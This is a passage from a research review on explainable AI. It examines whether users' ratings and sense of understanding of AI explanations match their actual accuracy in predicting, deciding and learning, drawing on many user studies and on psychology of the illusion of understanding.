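They give no source for this claim. The sentence before it cites *Evaluating Explanations*, by Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), for the related idea that an automated predictor can approximate human understanding. Pruthi and colleagues took passages that people had highlighted in film reviews to explain their judgments, randomly removed increasing amounts of the highlighting, and trained networks on what was left. The networks' accuracy correlated at −.72 with the amount removed. This correlation is strong, but it doesn't involve human ratings. It shows that networks learn less from damaged explanations, which is a much weaker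 claim.

Pruthi and colleagues tested how well 30 crowdworkers, split into three groups, could predict a model's outputs. They did not ask which explanations people preferred, because they believed users cannot tell whether an explanation reflects the computation behind a prediction. Each person read 40 film reviews with the model's predictions explained and guessed its output on 20 others. Accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with explanations based on the network's attention weights and 75% with randomly chosen words. None of the differences was significant. Attention-based explanations had been the most effective for networks trained to predict the model, but the test with people showed no sign of that advantage.

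Hase and others (2020) may offer better support. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) reports that they found automated measures of simulatability correlated moderately to highly with "human scores" from both experts and crowdworkers. This would support part of the claim by Sun and colleagues if those scores were opinions about quality, but if they came from a prediction task, it would only show that the same explanations help networks and people predict. Even that does not always hold. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compared algorithms with people and warns against treating an algorithm's accuracy as a measure of how useful an explanation is to a human.

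The answer also depends on what "utility" means. In the opening chapter of the thesis, Sun defines it as whether an explanation helps a person achieve a goal, and separates it from plausibility, which is whether the explanation seems coherent and understandable. If "human evaluation of utility" means task performance, it is likely to correlate positively with simulatability, since predicting a model is itself a task. If it means ratings, the studies that measured both provide little support for a positive correlation. The estimates from Hase and Bansal are slightly positive but compatible with zero, and in the alcohol study the causal group was more accurate than the control group but less satisfied.

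*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of xAI* (2022) provides clearer evidence for a positive relation. Each participant worked with one type of explanation and filled in a survey about it. The answers fell into three groups, which the study interprets as transparency, usability and simulatability. A scale combining all three correlated with performance. The simulatability answers are also self-reports, so the correlation is between people's impressions and their results. The study derived the scale from this experiment's data, and such scales often fit new data less well.

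## Do ratings predict how well people decide and learn with explanations?

Most people who use an AI system want to make a good decision or learn something, and predicting the system's outputs is at most a step towards that. Hase and Bansal found no clear relation between ratings and correct predictions, but ratings might be a better guide to how well people decide and learn. The experiments that measured ratings alongside these outcomes give mixed results. Ratings were least reliable when people compared two versions of an explanation, and several of the clearest failures involved an AI that was sometimes wrong.

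### Judging the fat in a meal

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments with photographs of 24 plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The researchers made it wrong on 25% of the plates. Because the AI was simulated, the results concern how people respond to different explanations, not how well an explanation method describes a real network.

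The AI gave two kinds of explanation, which Buçinca and colleagues call inductive and deductive. Inductive explanations showed four photographs of plates that the AI treated as similar, and deductive explanations listed the ingredients it had recognised. Either kind could expose a mistake. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the four example photographs showed fries.

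In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions (a form of forward simulation). They saw the true fat content of every plate, and each person was given examples as explanations for 12 plates and ingredient lists for the other 12. Accuracy was 64% with both. Someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have matched the AI on 75% of the plates, so neither kind seems to have been much use for this task. Even so, 62% of participants would rather have used the AI with examples to judge the fat content of food. Similarly, *HiBRIDGE* (2026) reports that people predicted a robot's decisions no better with the explanations they preferred.

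In the second experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, and got each kind of explanation for half of the plates. Another 19 saw the recommendation alone, and 18 had no AI.

| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
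| Deciding: share who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding: share who found this kind more helpful | 32% | 68% |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who made the decisions themselves preferred the ingredient lists to the examples, trusted them more and found them more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, they made the correct decision 15 percentage points less often with the lists than with the examples (p = .01). A researcher who chose between the two based on users' ratings would have picked the lists, even though people were worse at catching the AI's mistakes with them.

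Buçinca and colleagues conclude that preference and trust did not predict performance. Their results support this for cases where the AI was wrong, but not for overall accuracy, which did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. Overall accuracy was about 74% with examples and 73% with ingredient lists, based on weighting the figures in the table by how often the AI was right. Participants also reported understanding both kinds equally well, so this self-report matched overall accuracy.

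Which version is better also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people's accuracy stayed as it is in the table, ingredient lists would give higher overall accuracy when the AI was wrong on fewer than one plate in six. This calculation relies on the lists' three-point advantage when the AI was right, which could easily be due to chance.

Ratings and accuracy were both higher among people who saw explanations than among people who saw only the AI's recommendations. Those who saw explanations rated the AI as more helpful (3.78 against 3.26 out of 5), reported more trust and understanding, and made more correct decisions (74% against 68%, p = .02). The evidence for the gain in accuracy is weaker than the p-value suggests, because only 19 people saw recommendations alone and the test treated all 24 answers from each person as independent. Even with explanations, people did no better than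 if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have made them right 75% of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and report the same main results. They also had 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight of the 11 preferred the examples, as people had in the prediction experiment. The researchers suspect that speaking aloud made these participants pay more attention to the explanations. With so few people, the reversal could have other causes, but preferences plainly depended on what people were doing when the researchers asked, as well as on the explanations.

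### Learning from explanations with and without content

Learning is a stricter test than deciding with help, because learners eventually have to do without the explanation. Two papers from late 2025 compared three groups of learners, who received placebic explanations, "actionable" explanations with information they could use later, or no explanations. The papers have the same three authors and mostly the same design, but report separate experiments with different tasks and participants.

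Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught chess to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid jobs. The puzzles used two tactics: forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one. Participants had up to ten practice puzzles, in which an AI agent recommended a move after each mistake. For one puzzle, the placebic explanation was that the move was the most advantageous, which participants already knew from the recommendation. The actionable explanation was that the pawn would fork the king and the rook. Up to five test puzzles followed, without help, and each attempt received a score:

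$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}.$$

For example, a person who needed three moves would score about 0.129 by finishing in 20 seconds and 0.102 by finishing in 32.

In the second experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people chose when someone should start drawing Social Security, the US public pension. The correct ages came from an online calculator. In ten practice scenarios, everyone saw the correct ages after answering. The placebic explanations restated that these ages would pay the most, while the actionable ones gave reasons, for example that a person with a long life ahead gains from filing later because the monthly payments are higher. Participants then answered ten test scenarios without explanations. Their error was the number of years between the age they chose and the correct one.

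| | No explanations | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: practice score (higher is better) | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Chess: test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Pensions: practice error in years (lower is better) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Pensions: test error in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both tests, people who had received actionable explanations did significantly better than people who had received placebic ones (p = .024 in chess and p = .0025 for pensions). Their advantage over people who had received no explanations was not significant in chess. In the pension test, it was significant for the bonus participants earned (p = .036) but not for their average error (p = .073).

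After the chess test, 96 people rated their satisfaction with the practice section and the agent, and the explanatory power of the agent's explanations. None of these ratings differed significantly between the groups, but about 30 people per group is too few to show that the groups were equally satisfied.

The analysis of the chess scores left out 163 of the 371 test attempts because the participant had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. The remaining attempts came from 70 people. Some of the excluded attempts may have failed because the person had learned nothing, so removing them could have changed the comparison between the groups.

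The pension experiment is stronger evidence because it had 63 people in each group and tested directly whether ratings were equivalent, meaning that the true difference was less than half a point on the seven-point scale. Satisfaction ratings for the agents were equivalent by this test, though only narrowly (p = .048), so people liked an agent that taught them nothing about as much as one that gave them useful reasons.

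The other two ratings were inconclusive. People rated actionable explanations 0.30 standard deviations higher for explanatory power, but the difference was not significant (p = .091). An experiment of this size would miss a true difference of 0.30 more than half the time, so people may well have noticed that the actionable explanations contained more. Their ratings were still much less sensitive to this than the test, where the same two groups' errors differed by roughly 0.6 standard deviations.

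Ratings and performance were more closely related when Shymanski and colleagues compared individual people. Those who were more satisfied with the practice section made smaller errors in the pension test (r = −.39), as did those who gave the explanations more credit (r = −.32). Satisfaction with the agent had almost no relation to error (r = −.07). The first two ratings account for only about 15% and 10% of the variation in error.

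Even these correlations do not show that participants could judge the quality of the explanations. Participants saw their error and bonus after every test scenario and filled in the questionnaire after the test, so their ratings may reflect their results. One statement in the questionnaire was that the practice section had prepared them well for the test. Shymanski and colleagues also conclude that ratings depended more on how well people had done than on which explanations they had received.

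In both experiments, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves to teach a skill, and none of the explanations described a neural network. The results apply most directly to AI tutors, as Shymanski and colleagues note. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026) found a similar mismatch when it compared tools for writing software tests. Participants rated general-purpose AI as more helpful than a tutoring tool that left them to write the tests themselves, but the tests they produced with general-purpose AI did not cover significantly more of the software's requirements.

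### When the AI is wrong

The largest reversals between ratings and performance come from an experiment on how to display a language model's reasoning. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary text with an interactive graph in which boxes contained premises and conclusions, and lines showed which statements supported or opposed others. Both formats came from the same argument, so only the presentation differed.

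Each of the 204 participants used only one of the two formats and worked on either verbal logic puzzles or visual puzzles with patterns of shapes. For each of 15 questions, they gave an answer, read the AI's reasoning and then gave a final answer. The AI's reasoning led to a wrong answer on five of the questions.

On verbal puzzles, people given the graph followed the AI's wrong answers 14.4 percentage points less often than people given the text, and corrected them 12.7 points more often. But they were less satisfied, found the explanation less usable and thought they had learned less. On visual puzzles, people given the graph corrected the AI's mistakes 23.3 points less often and rejected its correct answers 18.6 points more often, but they were more satisfied, more engaged and more likely to call the reasoning helpful.

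Wang and colleagues tested nine self-reports on each type of puzzle, and eight of the 18 differences were significant, more than chance would likely produce. The benefit on verbal puzzles is less certain, because it appeared only on hard questions and the graph did not significantly improve people's overall ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

Perceived effort did not correspond to performance either. People found the graph more demanding on both types of puzzle, although it improved their performance on one of them and worsened it on the other. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of recommender systems by Delarue and others. People in that study found graph-based explanations more intuitive than lists of important features, but sometimes understood more from text.

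Ratings can also fail to match performance because people may be rating something other than what the task tests. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had people judge whether an AI had correctly solved difficult science and mathematics problems, which it had done half the time. Some participants saw only the answer, and others also saw one of four kinds of explanation. Those who read the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, and no other group did better. Those who saw only the answer judged 53.8% correctly. Yet participants rated reasoning traces and summaries of them as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer.

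These participants may have been right. A trace can help someone judge an answer without showing how the model produced it, and Palod and colleagues doubt that traces faithfully record a model's computation. With 25 people in each group, the 6.6-point difference in accuracy could also be due to chance.

A simple calculation shows how an explanation can persuade people without improving their decisions. Suppose an AI is right with probability $a$ on yes-or-no questions, and an explanation makes people accept its answers $\delta$ percentage points more often, whether the answers are right or wrong. People gain accuracy on the right answers and lose it on the wrong ones, so their overall accuracy changes by

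$$a\,\delta - (1-a)\,\delta = (2a-1)\,\delta.$$

If the AI is right half the time, the gains and losses cancel out no matter how persuasive the explanation is. If it is right 75% of the time, accuracy rises by half of $\delta$, but people could have gained as much just by trusting the AI more.

In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of news classification, people's average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 out of 7 after they saw an AI's labels and explanations, but their overall agreement with the reference labels stayed near 50%. Agreement rose from 68% to 76% where the AI had fully matched the reference labels and fell from 26% to 18% where it had fully diverged from them. The AI's labels and explanations appeared together, so the explanations may not have caused the increase in confidence. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which more confident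 participants tended to perform worse.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 participants predict people's incomes or students' exam results with the help of an AI that was right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, and others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The type of explanation affected how often people followed the AI (p = .03) but had no significant effect on their accuracy (p = .44). By the formula above, following such an AI five percentage points more often would raise accuracy by only two points, which the experiment could easily have missed. If people rate explanations by how convincing they are, a more persuasive explanation could get much higher ratings but barely change accuracy.

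### Experiments in which ratings and performance agreed

The clearest recent case in which ratings and performance agree comes from a study of spoken alerts, not explanations of a model. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 people watch a screen with 24 changing numbers from four drones and click on any number that became critical. One voice assistant described problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of time. The other shortened its alerts when the listener already had the information to complete them, and used the time it saved to mention other problems. People with the second assistant found more problems, found them sooner and were more likely to rate it helpful.

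Several features of this task could have helped people judge the assistant accurately. Both assistants gave only true alerts, so an alert could not persuade anyone of something false. People could check an alert immediately by looking at the number it referred to, and they rated the assistant after each scene, while they still remembered it. In the experiments with meals and logic puzzles, by contrast, an explanation could be clear and persuasive while supporting a wrong answer. But the drone experiment compared only two assistants, so the agreement between ratings and performance could be a coincidence.

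Ratings can be inaccurate even when the information people receive is true. In the pension experiment, the agent's answers were always correct, but people were about equally satisfied with the agent whether or not its explanations taught them anything. To judge a lesson, learners must estimate how well they would have done without it, and the people in this experiment had no way to see that.

Martens and others (2025) found that explanations people liked also improved their understanding of the model. According to Marusich and colleagues' summary, the study used a language model to turn SHAP scores, which show how much each attribute contributed to a prediction, into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases, and people who read them tended to understand the model's reasoning much better. The stories did not affect whether people's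 own decisions agreed with the AI's, and the results do not show that they would help people decide better.

Experience with a tool may also make self-reports more accurate, at least on average. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students without access to AI expected it to raise their test scores by 25.5 percentage points, while the actual effect was 3.9 points. Students who had been given access, most of whom had used it, estimated a gain of 3.0 points. The study examined AI help in general, not explanations of neural networks specifically, and individual students could still have been badly wrong about their own gains even though the average estimate was close.

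Researchers have compared ratings with performance for longer in studies of computer usability than in studies of explanations. Schuff and colleagues, who developed the predictability questionnaire, cite a meta-analysis by Nielsen and Levy that found a positive correlation overall between how much people liked a system and how well they performed with it, although the two measures sometimes led to opposite conclusions. There are too few experiments on explanations, and their tasks and questions differ too much, for a similar average to be very informative.

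## Why can an explanation feel clear and not help?

People usually judge an explanation as they read it, but they learn whether it helped only when they try to use it. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several reasons why the first judgment can be wrong. Most of the experiments behind these proposals were about lectures, household devices or general knowledge, and only a few used explanations of AI systems.

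### Easy to read

When something is easy to take in, people often assume they have understood it. Psychologists call this ease *processing fluency*. A short explanation with familiar words and a tidy layout is easy to take in whether or not it describes the network correctly, so people can feel they understand it, and that feeling may have little to do with what they have learned.

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty et al., 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which students watched a five-minute video of a lecturer. Some saw a fluent speaker, and others saw one who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly and haltingly. Students thought they would remember less from the second lecturer, but they recalled just as much.

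Deslauriers and colleagues found that students in their Harvard physics classes who rated the instructor as more effective also felt they had learned more, by about half a standard deviation. In interviews, students said they had taken "effective" to mean mainly clear explanations, good organization and a smooth flow. But each student gave both ratings in the same short survey, so part of this link could come from students who rate everything highly.

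*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared four types of AI explanation, including bar charts of the most important attributes and a description of the model's architecture. It measured people's understanding of what each explanation showed separately from their understanding of what it left unspecified. The types people found easiest were the ones whose visible content they understood well but whose unspecified content they misread. Four types are too few to establish a general pattern, and they differed in much more than ease. A cleaner test would give people the same explanation of a network in smooth and in clumsy wording, then compare their ratings with their accuracy.

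### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work, and often notice only when they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how each of four items works. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's explanation.

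Participants rated their understanding lower after writing explanations than before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list four causes that psychologists have proposed for why people overestimate their understanding. People who can name a system's parts may assume that they know how the parts work together. They may also overestimate how much they will remember of what they have just seen. They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain, and they get little practice in giving one. The first cause applies easily to a chart of attributes and weights, where someone who reads that a loan decision depended on income and credit history can name both but may not know how the model combines them.

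Chromik and colleagues tested the illusion with a model that predicted whether borrowers would miss a payment. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a table, with each cell coloured by its SHAP score. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages.

| Rating of own understanding | Supervised (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions alone | not asked | 4.33 |
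| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting eight of its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many they got right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations significantly raised the online group's ratings, but people in that group ended up less sure of their understanding than before they saw any explanation. The supervised group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, while guessing would have given 1.86. No group answered the questions without seeing explanations, so even this small advantage over guessing may have come from common sense about who repays loans.

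After writing, only the supervised group lowered its ratings significantly, as participants had in the 2002 experiments. The online group kept its ratings until it saw its results. People who learn that they got three out of eight right may well rate themselves lower, and would probably do so even if the explanations had helped somewhat. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so the study does not directly concern neural networks, although SHAP can also explain them.

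*Broad effects of shallow understanding*, a newer paper, reports three preregistered studies in which people who had tried to explain one thing also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. After explaining a zipper, for example, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. A fall in ratings may therefore mean that trying to explain something makes people more modest in general, without telling them which of their beliefs are wrong. If a researcher asked people to explain a network before rating an explanation method, the ratings might be lower but not necessarily better at distinguishing good methods from bad ones.

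### When effort feels like failure

People who take ease as a sign of understanding may also take difficulty as a sign that they are not learning. Deslauriers and colleagues tested this in their main experiment, with 149 physics students. Each student attended one ordinary lecture and one active class, on different topics. Both formats used the same handouts, slides and solutions for a given topic. In the active classes, students tried the problems in small groups before seeing the solution, while in the lectures the instructor solved the problems for them.

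At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test. Active classes raised test scores by 0.46 standard deviations and lowered the ratings by 0.56. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student after an active class would have outscored about two-thirds of those who heard a lecture. In follow-up interviews, 15 of 17 students called the active classes disjointed compared with the lectures.

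Other studies of teaching have had mixed results. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial, medical students felt they had learned more in active sessions. The paper suggests that students at that stage may be better at judging their own learning, or that the subject matter made the difference.

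The evidence on AI explanations is indirect. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the results on the verbal puzzles fit the pattern in the physics classes. But on the visual puzzles, people were more satisfied with the reasoning graph even though it took more effort, so effort does not always lower ratings.

Deslauriers and colleagues also tried to correct the mistake. Early in another course, the instructor spent 20 minutes explaining that a feeling of learning can mislead. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said they had become more positive about how well active learning works. Some would probably have come to this view from the classes alone. Nobody knows whether a similar warning would improve people's ratings of AI explanations.

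### Convincing, but wrong about the model

The causes so far concern how people judge their own understanding, but an explanation can also fail because it is wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. The paper's example is a system with an extra component that writes explanations of the model's decisions. Developers train this component on explanations written by people, so it learns to give the reasons a person would give. This training does not guarantee that the model used those reasons.

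People can keep believing an unfaithful explanation even after seeing many of the network's decisions. Suppose a network approves loans on the basis of postcode, but its explanations mention only income. If income and postcode point to the same decision for 80% of applicants, someone who believes the explanations will predict the network correctly 80% of the time and see little reason to doubt them. If they already assumed that income was decisive, the explanations have not improved their predictions at all. A test made up of the other 20% of cases would expose the problem, because they would get every one wrong.

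Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when faithfulness has legal consequences. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they go further and argue against plausibility as a goal. People explain things for several purposes, such as teaching, assigning blame or persuading, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that plausibility reflects the explainer's aim and is not a property of the explanation. Ease of understanding still matters, because a perfectly faithful list of a network's numbers would help almost nobody.

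Researchers cannot easily test how well people's ratings distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Sun points out that they cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use indirect measures of faithfulness that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Researchers could avoid this problem by using a simple system whose reasons are known, like the review classifier that Schuff, Adel and Vu built from word scores. They could then falsify some of the scores in the explanations and check whether people rate those explanations lower.

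### Reading too much into an accurate explanation

Even a faithful explanation can mislead people who use it to answer questions it was not designed for. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied this in *Explanation Navigator*, using a three-layer neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. They first interviewed nine people about three types of explanation. One type, individual conditional expectation (ICE), plots a curve for each attribute showing how an applicant's score would change if only that attribute changed.

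All nine people used the slope or shape of the curves to judge which attributes had mattered most to the applicant's current score. But the curves show what would happen if a value changed, not how much the present value contributed. People made up a rule for reading the chart and rarely concluded that the answer was missing.

Seeing all three types of explanation together did not reliably correct these mistakes. People often settled on one they found intuitive or informative and kept using it for questions that required the others. When another explanation seemed to agree, they took this as confirmation. An intuitive explanation can therefore do some harm by keeping people from looking elsewhere, although nine interviews are too few to tell how common this is.

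Xuan and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 316 people. Each person saw either ICE curves or a feature importance chart, which shows how much each attribute raised or lowered an applicant's score. One group had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. A second group could also ask a chatbot questions, and it told them when the explanation could not answer a question and why. The third group used the full Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that did the same but also supplied a different explanation that could answer the question.

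Participants later answered ten questions about new applicants, without the chatbot. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Feature importance: all questions | Feature importance: "cannot tell" questions | ICE: all questions | ICE: "cannot tell" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 49.3% | 28.7% | 40.1% | 16.4% |
| Limits disclosed | 61.5% | 49.7% | 49.2% | 34.3% |
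| Full Navigator | 76.0% | 65.7% | 72.0% | 60.6% |

Disclosing the limits made people more accurate with both types of explanation. With feature importance, it also made them less likely to agree that the explanation was sufficiently detailed (p < .05). The full Navigator brought that rating back up. A researcher who compared only the ratings for detail would have preferred the feature importance chart without the disclosure, even though people understood that version less well.

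The lower rating was reasonable, because the chart lacked information that people wanted, and those who knew its limits could better judge this. For ICE, the ratings for detail did not differ significantly. Ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not differ significantly for either type, even though accuracy with ICE curves rose from 40% to 72%.

Someone who answered "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60%, so part of the improvement could have come from people learning to choose that answer more often. But with feature importance, people who knew the limits also did better on the questions that the chart could answer (79.2%, compared with 67.6% for the chart alone), so they were not choosing "cannot tell" indiscriminately. Some of the published totals are slightly inconsistent with the separate scores for the two kinds of question. Based on those scores, the totals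 for feature importance should be about 44% without the chatbot and 72% with the full Navigator, but the gain is large with either set of totals.

The questions tested whether people read the explanation correctly. Someone who correctly answers "cannot tell" has avoided a mistake but still does not know what the network will do.

### Help without a feeling of clarity

People can also learn something useful without noticing. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, describes experiments in which people heard words in different voices over several days. Later they recognised words faster and more accurately when they heard them in the same voices. They had learned details of the voices while believing they were learning only the words.

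Something similar might happen with feature visualizations. Participants may notice that a new photograph shares a texture or a pattern of curves with the reference images and choose correctly without being able to name the similarity. This could explain why Borowski and colleagues were often surprised by correct answers, and why four of their participants thought their first "gut feeling" was more reliable. It would also fit the weak link between confidence and accuracy that Zimmermann and colleagues found for feature visualizations in 2023.

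Lucky guesses would produce some of the same results. Researchers could test for this with the published 2023 data by looking only at the answers people felt least sure of. If those were still right well over half the time, people must have been using some information in the images. That would not prove that the cues were unconscious, since someone who reports low confidence may still have had a weak reason in mind.

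*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, mentions a similar mismatch. Explanations that show how an algorithm works inside improved people's measured understanding but had no significant effect on how well they felt they understood. Researchers who drop explanation methods with mediocre ratings could therefore lose some that work.

### Philosophers on the sense of understanding

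Trout's main argument is about science, where people often accept an explanation because it "feels right". He thinks this feeling is a kind of confidence, and that confidence is a poor sign of truth. Ptolemy, for example, felt sure the earth was at the centre of the universe, and alchemists presumably found their theories satisfying too.

Trout traces the feeling partly to two biases, the first of which is *overconfidence*. In a 1977 experiment, people named the more frequent causes of death in the United States and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right about 99% of the time, but they were right only 73% of the time. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, that figure was only 85% to 90%.

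The second is *hindsight*. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated how likely various outcomes were. When they tried to recall their estimates three to six months later, 84% remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. People can make the same error with explanations of AI outputs, because they usually see the output along with the explanation. Once they know that a network classified a review as positive, the word "bittersweet" may seem to make that result obvious.

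Trout also worries that people stop looking for other explanations once they feel satisfied. Someone satisfied with "a dog's head" as the explanation of GoogLeNet's unit 143 would have no reason to generate the further images that pointed to fur.

Trout grants that the feeling sometimes accompanies very secure explanations, such as Darwin's account of the origin of species, but he claims that the feeling itself gives no good reason to believe an explanation. The philosopher Henk de Regt argued in a 2004 reply that understanding matters for knowledge and depends partly on people and their purposes. According to *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, both philosophers identify understanding with what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions, but they disagree about whether it is an objective property of a person or varies with the context. On either view,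 an image-choice task comes closer to measuring understanding than a slider does.

The philosopher Stephen Grimm argues that the feeling is reliable under some conditions. The experiments suggest what these might be. In the physics classes, the feeling of learning matched test scores better among students who already knew more physics (p < .05). Rozenblit and Keil found that people judge their knowledge of facts and procedures more accurately than their knowledge of mechanisms. Trout cites a 1987 study in which intensive feedback eliminated overconfidence, but he doubts that people who explain things in ordinary life or in science ever get such feedback.

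A 2024 survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reports that people new to AI benefit less from explanations than experts do and are more likely to be satisfied with them without good reason. But expertise only partly protects against this. Trout notes that physicists and economists are overconfident even about their own subjects, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may overestimate how deeply they understand, as lay people do. An expert who interprets a unit from its feature visualizations needs to test the interpretation on new images to get feedback that could correct such overconfidence.

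## Should self-reported helpfulness count as evidence of quality?

Ratings may be worth collecting even if they are only weakly related to accuracy. They could be good evidence of something else that matters, and task performance, the usual alternative, has its own problems. Whether a rating counts as evidence of quality depends largely on what someone wants to claim about the explanation.

### Explanations are for people

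The most basic argument for self-reports is that an explanation is always for someone. Hoffman and colleagues describe explanation as an interaction that depends on what users already know and what they want to do. Schuff and colleagues argue that an explanation exists only in relation to a system and the person who receives it. On this view, an explanation that confuses its users is bad even if it describes the network accurately, and asking users is the obvious way to learn whether it confuses them.

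An explanation's quality depends on its users, but that does not make their opinions the best measure of it. Schuff and colleagues give the example of a perfect explanation in Spanish, which is useless to someone who speaks only English. A prediction task would show this as clearly as a rating would, so the example supports testing explanations on the people who will use them, with either measure.

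The argument for counting self-reported helpfulness is stronger when people want an explanation for its own sake. Hoffman and colleagues list both practical reasons for seeking one, such as avoiding mistakes, and feelings, such as satisfaction or the end of curiosity. Someone who wonders why a streaming service recommended a film may have no further task on which to measure their performance. Even so, Hoffman and colleagues describe these as feelings about *having achieved* an understanding, and a false explanation can end the person's curiosity without telling them why the film was recommended.

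### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy scores from an experiment do not show whether people would use the explanation outside the experiment. Suppose explanation A raises accuracy by 10 percentage points among people who read it, but only 30% of users read it. Explanation B raises accuracy by 5 points among its readers, and 80% of users read it. If readers and non-readers are otherwise alike, A raises average accuracy across all users by 3 points and B raises it by 4, even though B helps its readers less.

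Schuff and colleagues claim that people will not use an explanation they dislike, even if it benefits them. They cite a 2019 study in which people's acceptance of AI correlated with how useful and trustworthy they thought it was. Their claim is probably too strong, since people use plenty of software they dislike at work. Buçinca and colleagues suggest more cautiously that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI and its explanations.

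Researchers can measure whether people use an explanation directly, by recording how often they open it when they are free to ignore it and whether they still open it after a month. A rating from a laboratory session, in which everyone has to look at the explanation, is a much less direct measure of use.

Effort is harder to observe, though response times help a little. Participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues answered faster with natural exemplars, which fits the comments that synthetic images were exhausting. But Biessmann and Refiano's participants also answered quickly when they had given up, so researchers still have to ask participants whether an explanation is tiring.

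People's comments can also reveal problems that no score would. One participant in the study by Schuff and colleagues understood why the model gave its answer but found nothing useful in the explanation. Another assumed that every answer was wrong until the system proved otherwise, which suggested to the researchers that a question needed rewording.

### Ratings are cheap

A questionnaire takes a few minutes and needs no answer key. This matters when the intended users are doctors, whose time is expensive, or when nobody knows the right answers. Researchers with twenty candidate methods might use ratings to pick three and measure task performance only for those.

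Using ratings instead of a prediction test does not always save much money. For single units in image networks, the 100-unit prediction study outlined earlier would cost about $630 in worker payments. *Position* (2020), a short paper on measuring explanations, accepts satisfaction ratings for one or a few explanations but argues that evaluation on a larger scale needs better "goodness" methods, in which researchers judge the explanation itself.

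Automatic scores are a poor replacement for ratings, though they cost even less. Schuff and colleagues cite a 2021 study that compared ten such scores with people's ratings of written explanations. The best of the ten had a rank correlation of only .29 with the ratings, averaged over three datasets.

Using ratings to choose which explanation methods to test makes sense only if the ratings correlate strongly enough with task performance. Few studies of explanations report that correlation, but usability researchers have calculated it for many other kinds of software.

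### Satisfaction and success in usability research

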